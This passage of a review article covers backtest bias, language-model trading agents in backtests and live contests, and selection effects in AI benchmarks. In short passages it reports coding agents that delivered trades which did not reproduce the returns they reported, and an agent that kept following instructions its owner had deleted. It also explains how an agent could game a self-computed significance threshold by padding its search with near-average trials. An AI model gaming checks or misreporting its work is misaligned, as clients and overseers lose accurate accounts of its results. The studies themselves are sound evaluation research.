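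The remedy is to count only the returns earned after a fund or strategy was chosen. Evans found that researchers could remove the incubation bias by dropping returns from before a fund received its ticker symbol, the code the public uses to look it up. Dropping small funds didn't remove the bias. A firm with many paper accounts can apply the same remedy by choosing candidates on their results in one period and judging them on their results in the next.

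### What a paper account can establish

Paper trading is good for finding practical faults, such as data that arrive late or a rule that needs tomorrow's prices. But in the forum discussion, Wiecki and colleagues pointed out that a backtest can reveal odd behaviour that a short period of paper trading would miss, since a few quiet months may contain no crash, merger or trading halt.

Paper trading is much worse at establishing an edge, because distinguishing skill from luck takes years, even with a clean record. Wiecki called Quantopian's six-month minimum "rather arbitrary." A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would lose money over six months about one time in four, so a firm that rejected every strategy that lost money would discard many good ones.

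Execution costs take far less time to measure if a firm runs a paper account and a small real account together on the same signals. Both hold nearly the same stocks, so market movements mostly cancel out of the difference between them. Suppose the strategy has a volatility of 16% a year and the difference between the accounts has a volatility of 1%. An average over y years has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{y}$, which after three months gives

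$$\frac{16\%}{\sqrt{0.25}} = 32\% \quad\text{for the strategy's return,} \qquad \frac{1\%}{\sqrt{0.25}} = 2\% \quad\text{for the shortfall.}$$

Three months of trading is long enough to notice that a real account is trailing the paper one by 5 percentage points a year, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the strategy makes money.

The small account measures costs only at its own size. An order for $1,000 of stock rarely moves the price, while one for $10 million may move it before the firm has filled half the order. A firm can learn how costs grow by increasing the real account in steps and comparing it with the paper account at each step. The comparison should use prices from before the firm's orders reached the market. In the AQR records, market impact averaged 9 hundredths of a percent, and only about 2.5 hundredths had reversed a day later. A paper account that buys after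 the real one would therefore pay much of the same impact, which would make the shortfall look too small.

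## AI trading agents in backtests

A trading agent built on a language model runs in a loop. At each decision time, a program collects prices, indicators and news into a prompt, asks the model for orders and sends them to a broker or a simulator. To backtest the agent, a researcher replays old prices and news through the same loop. This test has all the usual weaknesses of a backtest, and language models make two of them worse. First, the model's training data may include information about the test period, a form of look-ahead that checking the input data cannot detect. Second, an agent that designs strategies can backtest a hundred in about an hour and show its user only the best.

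Researchers rarely deal with either problem. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies. Of the 16 to which these questions applied, 11 gave no information about what the model might already know of the test period, and none corrected its results for the number of versions tried. Xu and colleagues picked the studies by hand, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. The developers of FinMem, a well-known agent, chose the risk setting that had the highest return in the test itself. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 systems and found that time-ordered data splits were reported for 50 and trading costs for 47.

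### Models that have read about the test period

Even when a backtest keeps future prices out of the prompt, a language model may have learned them in training. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested this by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any market data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. They had the right direction 75% of the time, while always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time. For windows after the model's training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which is not clearly different from zero. Recall of 2022 varied a lot between models, with a correlation of 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.06 for a small Llama model.

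The agents don't seem to have profited from this knowledge. Wang ran each test period once with real names and dates and once with aliases, day numbers and rescaled prices. Across 43 matched pairs, the agents earned 1.3 percentage points more with real names, but they also held more stock and showed no more skill at choosing it. Real names didn't improve GPT-5.6 Luna's 20-day forecasts either.

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger effects. The researchers tested five published agents, all running on GPT-4o, whose training cutoff was October 2023. They compared six months of 2021 with the last six months of 2024 because the market rose by almost the same amount in both periods, 13.8% and 13.4%. The agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period. In a separate quiz of 2,000 questions about prices and events from 2022 and early 2023, three leading models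 scored 85% or more on every type of question.

The quiz is good evidence that models remember market history, but the fall in returns is weaker evidence that the agents traded on it. As Xu and colleagues point out, market conditions also differ in a later test period, so a decline after the cutoff doesn't prove that memory was the cause. The difference between two half-year Sharpe ratios has a standard error of about 2, and the five agents share a model, a list of stocks and the same two periods, so their results aren't independent. Li, Zeng and colleagues also changed the prices, news and indicators in the prompts and found that 69% to 82% of predictions stayed the same. They attribute this to memory, but an agent that nearly always recommends buying would give the same result.

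Researchers therefore have to choose between long backtests that the model may remember and short ones from after the cutoff that contain too little data. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, try to make the long backtests usable. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a score. Their method computes the scores twice, once with the market data in the prompt and once with a prompt that asks the model to recall what happened, and then subtracts some of the second set:

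$$\text{adjusted score} = (1+\alpha)\times\text{score with data} - \alpha\times\text{score from recall}.$$

Here α is the strength of the subtraction, not a return. It is larger when the model is unusually confident about a given stock and date, and it drops to zero when the model is less confident than usual. In backtests from 2010 to 2020, the method lowered one model's returns by an average of 67%, the largest correction among the five models tested. It changed the three larger models' average Sharpe ratios by no more than 0.10 in 2025, after their training cutoffs. Memory would produce this pattern, but so would the method's design, which weakens the subtraction when the model is unsure. All five models were small, and a larger one may recall more or use what it recalls differently.

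### Results that fade outside the original window

Many of the disappointing results can be explained without memory. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a testing framework called FINSABER. They first reran FinMem over the same six months its developers had used, from October 2022 to April 2023. The table gives the Sharpe ratios.

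| Stock | FinMem, as published | Rerun with GPT-4o-mini | Rerun with GPT-4o | Buy and hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 2.68 | 0.93 | 0.40 | −0.34 |
| Netflix | 2.02 | 1.70 | 0.90 | 1.33 |
| Amazon | 0.23 | 0.30 | −0.97 | −0.46 |
| Microsoft | 1.44 | −0.55 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

Most of the published advantage disappeared even on the original dates and stocks. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, so even the original figures were weak evidence of skill.

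Li, Kim and colleagues then extended the test to the years from 2004 to 2024. On Tesla, FinMem's Sharpe ratio was 0.64, compared with 0.63 for holding the stock. On Netflix, it was 0.29, compared with 0.62. To avoid survivorship bias, the researchers also drew stocks at random from the historical membership of the S&P 500. Across 91 such stocks, the average Sharpe ratio was 0.32 for buying and holding, 0.09 for a second agent called FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. The models' training data covered most of those 20 years, which should have helped the agents if they could use what the models had memorized.

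### News from after the close

A backtest can also give an agent future information by mistiming the news. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date, so a headline published at 16:05 appears next to that day's 16:00 closing price. The simulated agent can then trade on the news at a price the market set before the news came out.

Wang shows the effect with a simple rule that uses no language model. It buys a stock for one day after a headline reports good earnings or a better outlook, and sells short after bad news. On 2026 data, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per trade when headlines were matched by date and trades were made at the close. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when headlines were released at their actual publication time and trades were made at the next open. The whole profit under date matching came from trades on the 178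 headlines published after the close, which earned 103 basis points each on average, so the other 266 trades must have lost an average of about 16.

The same mistake made little difference to the agents' returns in Wang's tests. Giving two models the evening's headlines early changed their total returns by an average of −1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about three points. Wang still filled their orders at the next open, when the price already reflected the news. Even when Wang recalculated the affected decisions from the earlier closing price, the gain was only 0.53% over five days and not statistically significant. The agents also did about as well with no headlines or with headlines about a different company. They preferred stocks with good news, but for these large companies the news score had almost no relation to the next week's return.

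Wang's program checks a backtest for leaks of this kind by replaying the model's recorded replies in a copy of the market where everything after a chosen day is random. If any prompt from before that day changes, information from the future has leaked into it. Wang tested the program on 48 planted leaks, and it caught all of them when the chosen days were days when the agent traded. An earlier version used fixed days. In the 2026 runs, where the agent decided only every fifth day, none of the fixed days was a decision day, and this version missed every leak that lasted a single day.

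Some users ask an agent to write the whole backtest, which adds opportunities for error. *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents over 120 sessions, in which the agent had to find its own data and test a strategy for a simulated client. The agent built the strategy the client wanted in 25 sessions, and in 14 of those it also respected the data cutoff and avoided look-ahead. The delivered trades did not reproduce the reported returns in any of those 14. The simulated client still approved the work in 23% of all sessions.

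### Where the agents' returns came from

Wang tested six models from four companies in three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and January to November 2026, when the market rose. The agents chose among 56 large American companies after every fifth close. They could buy but not sell short, and they paid realistic trading costs. For each of the 91 runs, Wang estimated how much of the daily return came from exposure to common factors:

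$$r_t - r_{f,t} = \alpha + \beta_1\,\text{market}_t + \beta_2\,\text{size}_t + \beta_3\,\text{growth}_t + \beta_4\,\text{momentum}_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

No run had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, the four exposures accounted for 78% of the return, with gains and losses both counted as positive amounts. For example, if exposures added 7 percentage points and alpha subtracted 2, the exposures' share would be 7/(7+2), or 78%.

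A single run is a weak test because the standard error of its alpha was about 7.2% a year. An agent with a true alpha of 5% would reach significance only about one time in ten. Averaging over all the runs gives a more informative estimate of −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. That interval may be too narrow, because the runs cover only three markets and all the agents in a given period traded the same stocks on the same days. The list of stocks should have helped the agents, however, because it consists of today's largest companies, which as a group returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for an S&P 500 fund.

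Wang also compared each trade with the same trade in a random stock from the same sector. Runs without skill would rank, on average, at the 50th percentile of these random versions, and the actual average was the 54th. The small Llama model, which usually bought one stock and held it, had the highest average alpha of any model in any period, 7.7% in 2020.

The agents' timing was poor in 2020. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at the low in March and 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. A simple trend-following rule beat every model's average return in 2020 and 2026. But it was the best of five textbook rules Wang tried, so its record also benefits from selection.

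Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. If results follow a normal distribution, a gap of that size implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. Six identical models, run once each, would then show a gap of about 12 points between the best and the worst. The actual gap between the models' average returns in 2026 was 8.7 points. To detect a true difference of 3 points between two models at two standard errors, a researcher would need about

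$$n = 2\left(\frac{2 \times 4.6}{3}\right)^2 \approx 19$$

runs of each. Even that would measure only the randomness in the models' replies. Every run trades the same days, so more runs don't show whether the better model was simply suited to that market.

Changes to the prompt are just as easy to misjudge. In a pilot with three models, adding four risk rules raised returns by an average of 7.3 percentage points and helped in eight of nine comparisons. When Wang repeated the test with one of those models and two seeds per period, the same rules lowered returns by 7.5 points. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out zero effect. The rules' one reliable effect was to make the agent hold less stock. A developer who stopped after the pilot would probably have kept the rules because they seemed to raise returns.

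### A hundred trials behind one result

Other agents write trading rules and leave the trading to ordinary software. Eray Gençay studied one such agent in *What survives honest evaluation?*, using GPT-4.1 and prices for 453 large American stocks. The agent proposed 100 strategies, and a program tested them on data from 2017 to 2021. The log contained 102 trials, including a few reference strategies. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding the stocks in equal amounts.

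The best score expected from luck alone was 1.21, so the deflated Sharpe ratio was 86%, below the usual 95% threshold. From 2022 to 2025, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.18 and gained 4.7% in total, while an equal-weighted portfolio of the stocks gained 40.8%. The estimated probability of backtest overfitting had been only 1%, because most of the other candidates lost money, which kept the median low.

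A failed test doesn't prove that a strategy is worthless. Gençay repeated the search five times with 18 trials each, and the agent found the same family of strategies every time. None of the five winners had passed the deflated test, but all of them made money from 2022 to 2025, with Sharpe ratios between 0.59 and 0.70. An S&P 500 fund had a ratio of 0.67 over the same years, so the winners may have earned little more than the market's return.

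Gençay also planted a strategy that used the next day's return. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the development years and 51.5 in the holdout, and it passed the deflated test with a score of 100%. To prevent look-ahead, Gençay's system lets agents build strategies only from approved components, none of which uses future data. This is more reliable than an instruction in the prompt, but it still depends on those components being free of errors.

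### Corrections built into the search

These tests applied the correction after the search. Gençay's later study, *Can a search hold its own bar?*, applied the correction to each candidate strategy as the agent proposed it. A strategy had to beat both the previous best and a threshold based on all the trials so far, and the program checked the winner again at the end. Of 37 searches with this rule, 36 returned no certifiable strategy, while all 16 searches without it returned a strategy.

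The rule didn't help the agents find better strategies. For every search of either kind, the 95% interval for the chosen strategy's later Sharpe ratio included zero. The intervals typically extended about 0.9 in each direction, so they exclude only large edges. Gençay also didn't test whether a planted strategy with a modest real edge would pass the rule. Such a strategy probably wouldn't have passed, because the minimum threshold after 100 trials was about 0.88, and a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would exceed that in a five-year backtest only about 20% of the time.

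An agent can change the threshold if it depends on the agent's own trials. As in the deflated Sharpe ratio, the threshold is the standard deviation of the trial scores multiplied by the expected best draw. Suppose an agent has run 50 trials whose Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.50, and then adds 30 that score exactly the average. The sum of squared deviations stays at 49 × 0.50² = 12.25, but the variance falls because that sum is now divided by 79 instead of 49.

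| | 50 trials | 80 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the scores | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Expected best draw, in standard deviations | 2.28 | 2.45 |
| Threshold | 1.14 | 0.97 |

A strategy with a ratio of 1.05 would fail after 50 trials and pass after 80, even though the agent has done more searching and found nothing better. Gençay shows that one average trial changes the threshold by a fraction of roughly

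$$-\frac{1}{2N}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\ln N}\right),$$

which is negative whenever N is 3 or more. The spread shrinks faster than the allowance for extra trials grows.

Gençay tested two defences. One sets a minimum variance of 0.12, taken from earlier searches. In the example, this stops the threshold from falling below 0.88, which it reaches after about 53 average trials. The other never lets the threshold fall, so it would stay at 1.14. That removes the loophole but makes the test stricter, because an early group of widely scattered scores raises the threshold for the rest of the search.

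When Gençay inserted 30 near-average trials into 12 recorded searches, the unprotected threshold fell by a median of 0.18. With the minimum variance it fell by 0.05, and with the other defence it didn't fall at all. The evidence that agents exploit the loophole on their own is slight. When GPT-4.1 could see an unprotected threshold, 69% of its candidates were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it couldn't. Each figure comes from only three searches.

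Agents produce many similar candidates. By one of Gençay's measures, 100 candidates contained only six to eight independent patterns of returns. A search can also stop early with little effect on later results. One version ended the search once the threshold had stayed at or above the best score for three trials in a row. It stopped after eight or nine trials and cost about $0.10, compared with $1.80 for a full search.

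### Evidence for a real edge

Language models may be able to extract some information from news before prices reflect it. When GPT-5.6 Luna rated the tone of headlines in Wang's data, its ratings had a small but statistically significant rank correlation of 0.021 with the next day's returns. Trading on the ratings would have meant replacing 82% of the chosen stocks every day, and a cost of 2.7 basis points per trade would have removed the profit, compared with an average cost of 13 basis points in the AQR trading records. Wang also cites research in which GPT's ratings of headlines published after its training cutoff predicted later returns, more strongly for small companies. The model can't have memorized those returns, but small companies' shares cost more to trade.

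Li, Zeng and colleagues claim the largest edge, for an agent they built called FactFin. It uses the language model to write trading rules and favors rules whose decisions change when the market data change. From July 2024 to June 2025, after GPT-4o's training cutoff, FactFin earned an average of 102% across six assets, including Tesla and Bitcoin, compared with 37% for buying and holding the same assets. Three earlier agents also beat buying and holding on all six, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's account of profits that vanish after the cutoff.

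FactFin did better on every asset, so luck on one of them can't explain the result. But the size of the gain is a reason for caution. FactFin's Sharpe ratio averaged 1.79 per asset. If the six assets' returns had a pairwise correlation of 0.3, an equal mix of them would have a ratio of about 2.8, above the highest true ratios that Pav expects. The researchers also compared several versions of FactFin and six underlying models on the same year, so it was no longer an untouched holdout. GPT-4o, the model behind the main results, had the highest return of the six, although even the lowest averaged 89%. Running the unchanged system on data from after June 2025 would be a better test.

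Nearly all of these agents worked from public prices and news, mostly for large companies. Several tests used models as old as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the newer models Wang tested were small or mid-sized and made each decision in a single reply, without tools. An agent with private data or a faster news feed might do better. Wang advises developers to supply the edge themselves and use the agent to trade on it.

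## AI trading agents in live markets

A language model can't have memorised prices that don't exist yet, so live trading removes the form of look-ahead that is hardest to find in a backtest. However, several well-known live tests use paper trading instead of real money, and most have lasted a few weeks.

### Public arenas

*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent Market Arena, where four agent designs, each run on five models, made one decision a day from August 1 to September 30, 2025. The orders were simulated, and the formula for returns leaves out trading costs. Some agents did very well. InvestorAgent, running on GPT-4.1, gained 40.8% on Tesla with a smaller maximum loss than the stock and a Sharpe ratio of 6.47, against 6.00 for holding the stock. HedgeFundAgent gained 23.7% on BioMarin, a drug company whose shares fell over the period.

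Qian and colleagues conclude that agents consistently beat buying and holding. Counting their results by asset gives a less favourable picture.

| Asset | Buy and hold | Best agent | Agents that beat holding, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 46.9% | 40.8% | 0 |
| BioMarin | −6.9% | 23.7% | 16 |
| Bitcoin | 0.7% | 5.0% | 2 |
| Ethereum | 18.6% | 39.7% | 5 |

Most of the wins came on the only asset that fell, where an agent that never traded would also have won. The five wins on Ethereum amount to one result, because HedgeFundAgent earned exactly 39.66% with all five models. Changing the model apparently made no difference to its trades. Other designs were far more sensitive to the choice of model. TradeAgent lost 38.7% on Tesla with GPT-4.1 but gained 21.9% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

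*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models from August 18 to October 24, 2025, again with simulated orders. Every model made money trading 15 large American stocks, gaining between 1.8% and 6.3%. None could sell short, so a rising market would have helped them all. The models also traded on Polymarket, a site where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. There, 17 of the 21 lost money and the median loss was 22%. A model's success in one market had almost no relation to its success in the other.

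Yu, Li and You argue that the models weren't guessing, because acting on each decision several days late lowered the average Polymarket return by about 2 percentage points. That drop is small compared with the differences between models, and a two-day delay did no harm on stocks. Over fifty trading days, a Sharpe ratio also has a standard error of about 2.2, which is larger than the gap between the models' lowest and highest ratios on stocks, 0.60 and 2.64.

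The American company Nof1 used real money in its contest, Alpha Arena. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), six models started with $10,000 each on October 18, 2025 and traded cryptocurrency perpetuals for 17 days without human help. Perpetuals are futures contracts with no expiry date, and in this contest they allowed positions up to 20 times larger than the deposit behind them. Qwen3-Max gained 22.3% and DeepSeek V3.1 gained 4.9%, while the other four lost between 31% and 63%. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives final balances from Nof1's founder, which show the same two models gaining but put Claude Sonnet 4.5's loss at 42% instead of 31%.

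Luck could easily produce a spread this wide. In Qian and colleagues' data, Ethereum's daily returns had a standard deviation of about 4.5%, which grows to about 19% over 17 days, or 37% for a trader whose positions are worth twice the account. The best and worst of six traders with no skill, making independent bets of that size, would finish about 94 percentage points apart on average, compared with 85 for the six models. The models' average loss of 28% is slightly harder to attribute to luck, since the average of six such traders would have a standard error of about 15 points. But the models traded in the same market on the same days, so their results weren't independent.

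In a second contest, from November 20 to early December 2025, eight models traded tokens that track American technology stocks, under four sets of rules. Only 6 of the 32 accounts made money, and all 32 together lost about a third of their $320,000. The best model, Grok 4.20, gained 34.6% under the rules that let it see its rivals' standings and 12.1% over all four of its accounts. Qwen, which had won the first contest with only 43 trades, made 1,418 trades in one of its accounts.

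Results across several contests are better evidence than any single ranking. Sina reports that Flat Circle tracked 11 such contests and found that the median model made money in only two. ThinkAdvisor (2026) also found that most systems lost money, traded too much and made very different decisions when given identical instructions. In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, a live test in currency markets, returns ranged from a 9.9% gain for Qwen to a 15.1% loss for DeepSeek, and the models that traded more didn't reliably earn more.

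### Two fleets of agents

DX Research Group, a company that builds trading agents, has published a much larger record. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis et al., 2026) covers two of its systems. In the first, DX Terminal Pro, customers funded 3,505 accounts with their own money, and an agent running on a Qwen model managed each one from February 26 to March 18, 2026. The agents traded 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value depends mostly on internet popularity.

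16.2% of the accounts finished with a profit, and the median account ended with 49.2% of its starting value. Yet customers' withdrawals totaled 92% of their deposits. Results must have been very uneven, or customers must have withdrawn a lot of money that the agents had hardly traded.

Fees made it hard for the agents to profit. Each swap cost 2.3%, so an account that swapped its whole balance 30 times would lose half of it to fees. Accounts averaged about 86 transactions each, though many were probably for only part of the balance. The 3,505 accounts also weren't independent tests, because they all used the same model and often made similar trades. On March 1, 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour.

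The second fleet traded perpetuals from June 8 to August 15, 2026, with around 100 agents active at a time. Most had paper accounts of $10,000, and a few customers traded small amounts of real money. Over the last four days, the agents made a profit on 41% of their round trips (a purchase and the matching sale, or the reverse), compared with 50% for a sample of human retail traders on the same exchange.

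That comparison is weaker than it looks. The simple standard error of the 41%, based on 353 round trips, is 2.6 percentage points. But Barton and colleagues warn that errors calculated this way are about 2.5 times too small, because trades on the same day share the same market. With their correction, the error is about 6.5 points, so the 9-point gap is only 1.4 standard errors. The agents also bet on rising prices more often than the human traders did, which could help or hurt them over any four-day period.

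The fleet's losses over a longer period are more convincing. From June 8 to July 26 it lost $217,000 at a standard fee, and it would have lost $148,000 with no fees. Real trading would probably have gone worse, because the simulated accounts paid no slippage (the gap between the expected price and the actual one) and no funding (a regular payment between traders on opposite sides of a perpetual). The simulator also let losing positions survive about twice as long as the real exchange would before liquidating them, or closing them by force.

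Barton and colleagues built both systems, and outsiders can check only summary data. They had little to gain from reporting that their agents lost money, but the company is also developing the remedies they recommend, such as training a model on their own trading records.

### Leverage, settings and screen layout

The fleet's clearest fault was that it typically used the same leverage, the size of a position relative to the deposit behind it, however much the price had been moving. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how much the price had moved before the agent traded, and median leverage was 5.0 in every group.

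Hourly returns had a standard deviation of 0.31% in the least volatile group and 1.75% in the most volatile. If hourly moves are independent, five times leverage turns these into daily swings of about 7.5% and 43% of the deposit. To keep risk the same in both groups, an agent would have had to cut its leverage from 5 to about 0.9. Instead, the share of positions liquidated rose from 0.7% to 4.3%, and the median return fell from −0.11% to −0.98%.

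Leverage depended heavily on the risk level customers chose, from 1 to 5. Each step up added about 0.43 to the agent's leverage. Trend-following agents set to the maximum trading frequency held about 11% of the positions but had 62% of the liquidations. Customers who chose those settings may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the settings caused all of those liquidations.

Asking an agent to think about the danger didn't help. Before opening a position, some agents calculated how far the price would have to move to liquidate it. They took positions of the same size anyway, and were liquidated more often than the others (5.8% of the time against 1.2%). Barton and colleagues think agents did this calculation mainly when they already meant to trade aggressively.

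The layout of the information also mattered. Each agent saw a short list of coins that included the day's three biggest gainers. The third-biggest gainer attracted 290 trades, while the fourth, which wasn't on the list, attracted 160. Coins just above and below the cut-off were otherwise very similar, so the difference in trades is good evidence that the list itself changed what the agents bought. A backtest that presents the same prices in a different layout may therefore be testing a different strategy.

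The choice of model seemed to matter less. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded situations with three advanced models and found no measurable difference in decision quality. When they repeated situations in which the model had to trade, two Qwen models changed their choice in 90% to 95% of cases and Claude Fable 5 in 35%. Timing also added noise. In one pair of live tests, the same agent made $21 on one schedule and lost $88 on another that differed by 15 minutes.

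A fixed exit rule would have helped more than a better model. The researchers calculated that closing each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have added 0.39 percentage points to the average return per position, mostly by preventing liquidations. Even with the best of the 16 exit rules they compared, the agents would have lost about 0.1% per position.

### A paper account that beat the index

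*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest favourable record. Its paper-trading account started with $100,000 and gained 34.5% from March 11 to August 28, 2026, while an S&P 500 fund gained 14.4%. The account also took far more risk. Its maximum drawdown was 26.8%, compared with 6.3% for the fund, and its Sharpe ratio was lower. An investor who kept about three quarters of their money in cash and put the rest in this strategy would have had roughly the same maximum drawdown as the fund, but would have gained only about 8%.

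The result also isn't evidence about a language model. Jia and colleagues designed the system so that Claude Haiku 4.5 would rate company news and the economy, while ordinary software bought the ten or so stocks that had recently risen the most. When those ratings aren't available, simple fallback formulas replace them, and the account ran on these formulas for the whole period.

Jia and colleagues replayed the same months with and without the model to measure what it would have added. The three versions returned between 55.5% and 58.7%. The version that gave the model the most control let it set how much cash to hold, and performed about as well as keeping a fixed 5% cash reserve. The model's news ratings correctly predicted the direction of a stock's next move 49.4% of the time, while always guessing "up" would have been right slightly more than half the time.

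### Faults that appeared only in operation

Zhang and Li (2026), in *AllPath*, report on a personal trading agent that Zhang operated on a paper account from August 2026. They don't report a return because less than eight weeks of trading was too little to support a claim of good or bad performance. The useful part of their record is a list of what went wrong.

For several days, all four of the agent's strategies had the status "draft", so the software did not monitor their stop-losses, the rules for selling when a price falls too far, though every screen showed the strategies as normal. On another occasion, the broker's system reported success without returning an order number, and the software recorded trades that never happened. This used up five rules that could each trigger only once. The operator found both faults by hand after every automatic check had missed them.

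A backtest couldn't have revealed these problems, because the trading logic was fine and the faults were in the connections between the software, the broker and the operator's screen. Barton and colleagues encountered similar faults. In one 48-hour period, a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without the protective orders they should have had. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under instructions that its owner had deleted, and was still citing those instructions three weeks later.

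Backtesting might have exposed some faults in AllPath earlier. One strategy limited its positions to "12", meaning 12%, but the software measured positions as decimals such as 0.2, so the limit never applied. A backtest that ran the same file could have revealed the error by producing oversized positions. The agent instead noticed the mistake in its nightly review, and the operator approved the correction.

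The agent could also propose changes to its own rules during those nightly reviews. At first the operator had to approve each change, and rejected two of six. For the next five weeks, changes took effect automatically if they passed a set of software checks, and all 56 passed. The operator removed 11 of the 19 rules added this way, typically after about eight days. Because the rules kept changing, even a perfect backtest of the original ones would soon have been out of date.

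### The same agent in a backtest and live

None of these projects published a backtest of a language-model agent before launch and then compared it with the same agent's live results. Jia and colleagues came closest. They later built a replay of the fallback rules, and it beat the actual paper-trading account by 25.8 percentage points over the same dates.

Overfitting can't explain that gap, because both records cover the same period. Much of it probably came from 17 sessions between March 18 and April 10, when the account made no trades because only a report-writing program was running. The account also kept shares that the replay would have sold. After trading resumed, the daily returns of the account and the replay had a correlation of 0.985. When Jia and colleagues restarted the replay on August 11 from the account's actual holdings, the two finished within 0.6 points of each other.

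The cryptocurrency experiment by Yu, Zhou and colleagues tested the same methods in backtests and then in live trading, but it covers many kinds of AI method.

### Agents with customers' money

Brokers have begun to let customers trade through AI agents. harbourfrontquant reports in *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?* that the American broker Robinhood has introduced a service for this. DX Terminal Pro also traded its customers' money, and its median account lost half its money. According to Sina, Chinese brokers and asset managers are more cautious and mostly use language models for research, leaving trading decisions to conventional software and human reviewers.

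Public results may understate how well AI trading agents perform. In *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, magis calls the results so far indistinguishable from random, but notes that they come mainly from outsiders trading in markets popular with amateurs. A firm with a profitable agent would have good reason to keep quiet, since competitors could copy it. This would bias public results downward, whereas selection biases advertised backtests upward, but nobody can tell from public results how many such firms exist.

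Nof1's founder concluded from the two contests that handing money to a language model doesn't work yet. The company raised $15 million in May 2026 and plans to hold another contest before it launches a platform where the public can build agents. It intends to make future tests longer and to add two baselines that the first contest lacked, buying and holding and a simple momentum rule.

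## Whether choosing AI systems by benchmark score inflates the score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers compare AI systems by their benchmark scores much as investors compare strategies by their backtests, and picking the top scorer favors lucky results in both cases. But luck affects scores much more on some benchmarks than on others, so picking the top scorer inflates the score on some and hardly matters on others.

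### The best of twenty equal agents

Suppose a company tests 20 agents, each with a true success rate of 60%, on 100 tasks that it marks as pass or fail. The standard error of one agent's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 4.9 \text{ percentage points}.$$

By the earlier formula for the best of many trials, the highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. With a mean of 60% and a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, the winner would average about 60 + 1.87 × 4.9 = 69%, but would average 60% on new tasks.

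| Tasks | Standard error, in points | Average score of the best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9 | 73% |
| 100 | 4.9 | 69% |
| 500 | 2.2 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 61% |

A developer who wants a smaller error can often write more tasks, while a trader has to wait years for more prices.

The table assumes that the agents' luck is independent. In practice they usually take the same tasks, and an easy set raises every score without affecting who wins. Similar agents also tend to fail on the same tasks. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers in pairs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. For equally accurate systems, that implies a correlation of

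$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1 - 0.85}{1 - 0.62} \approx 0.6.$$

As with correlated backtests, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so the best of 20 agents this similar would score about 66% on 100 tasks instead of 69%. Luck that raises or lowers all their scores together has a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and it still matters to someone deciding whether any of them is good enough.

### Rebuilt tests for image classifiers

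For almost a decade, researchers tuned image classifiers against the same public test images, which should have inflated the classifiers' scores. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for two leading benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They followed the original procedures for collecting and labelling images as closely as they could, then ran existing models on the new sets.

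Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, but the rankings barely changed. The best model moved from first place to third, and AlexNet, a much older model, stayed in 64th.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop: chance in the new sample, harder images and overfitting to the old test. Chance accounts for about one point at most. The newer models fell least, though they should have fallen furthest if overfitting were the main cause, because their developers had the most past results to learn from. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with 1.11 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.69 for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues also recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest of their new images, which suggests that the new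 test was harder.

This argument doesn't rule out a little overfitting. On a harder test, a model that starts near 100% has less room to fall than one that starts at 85%, so the newer models might have fallen least even if their scores were slightly inflated. But simply selecting the highest scorer could not have produced a drop this large, because the best of 1,000 independent, equally accurate models would beat its own true accuracy by only about 0.6 points on ImageNet's original test of 50,000 images.

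### Kaggle competitions

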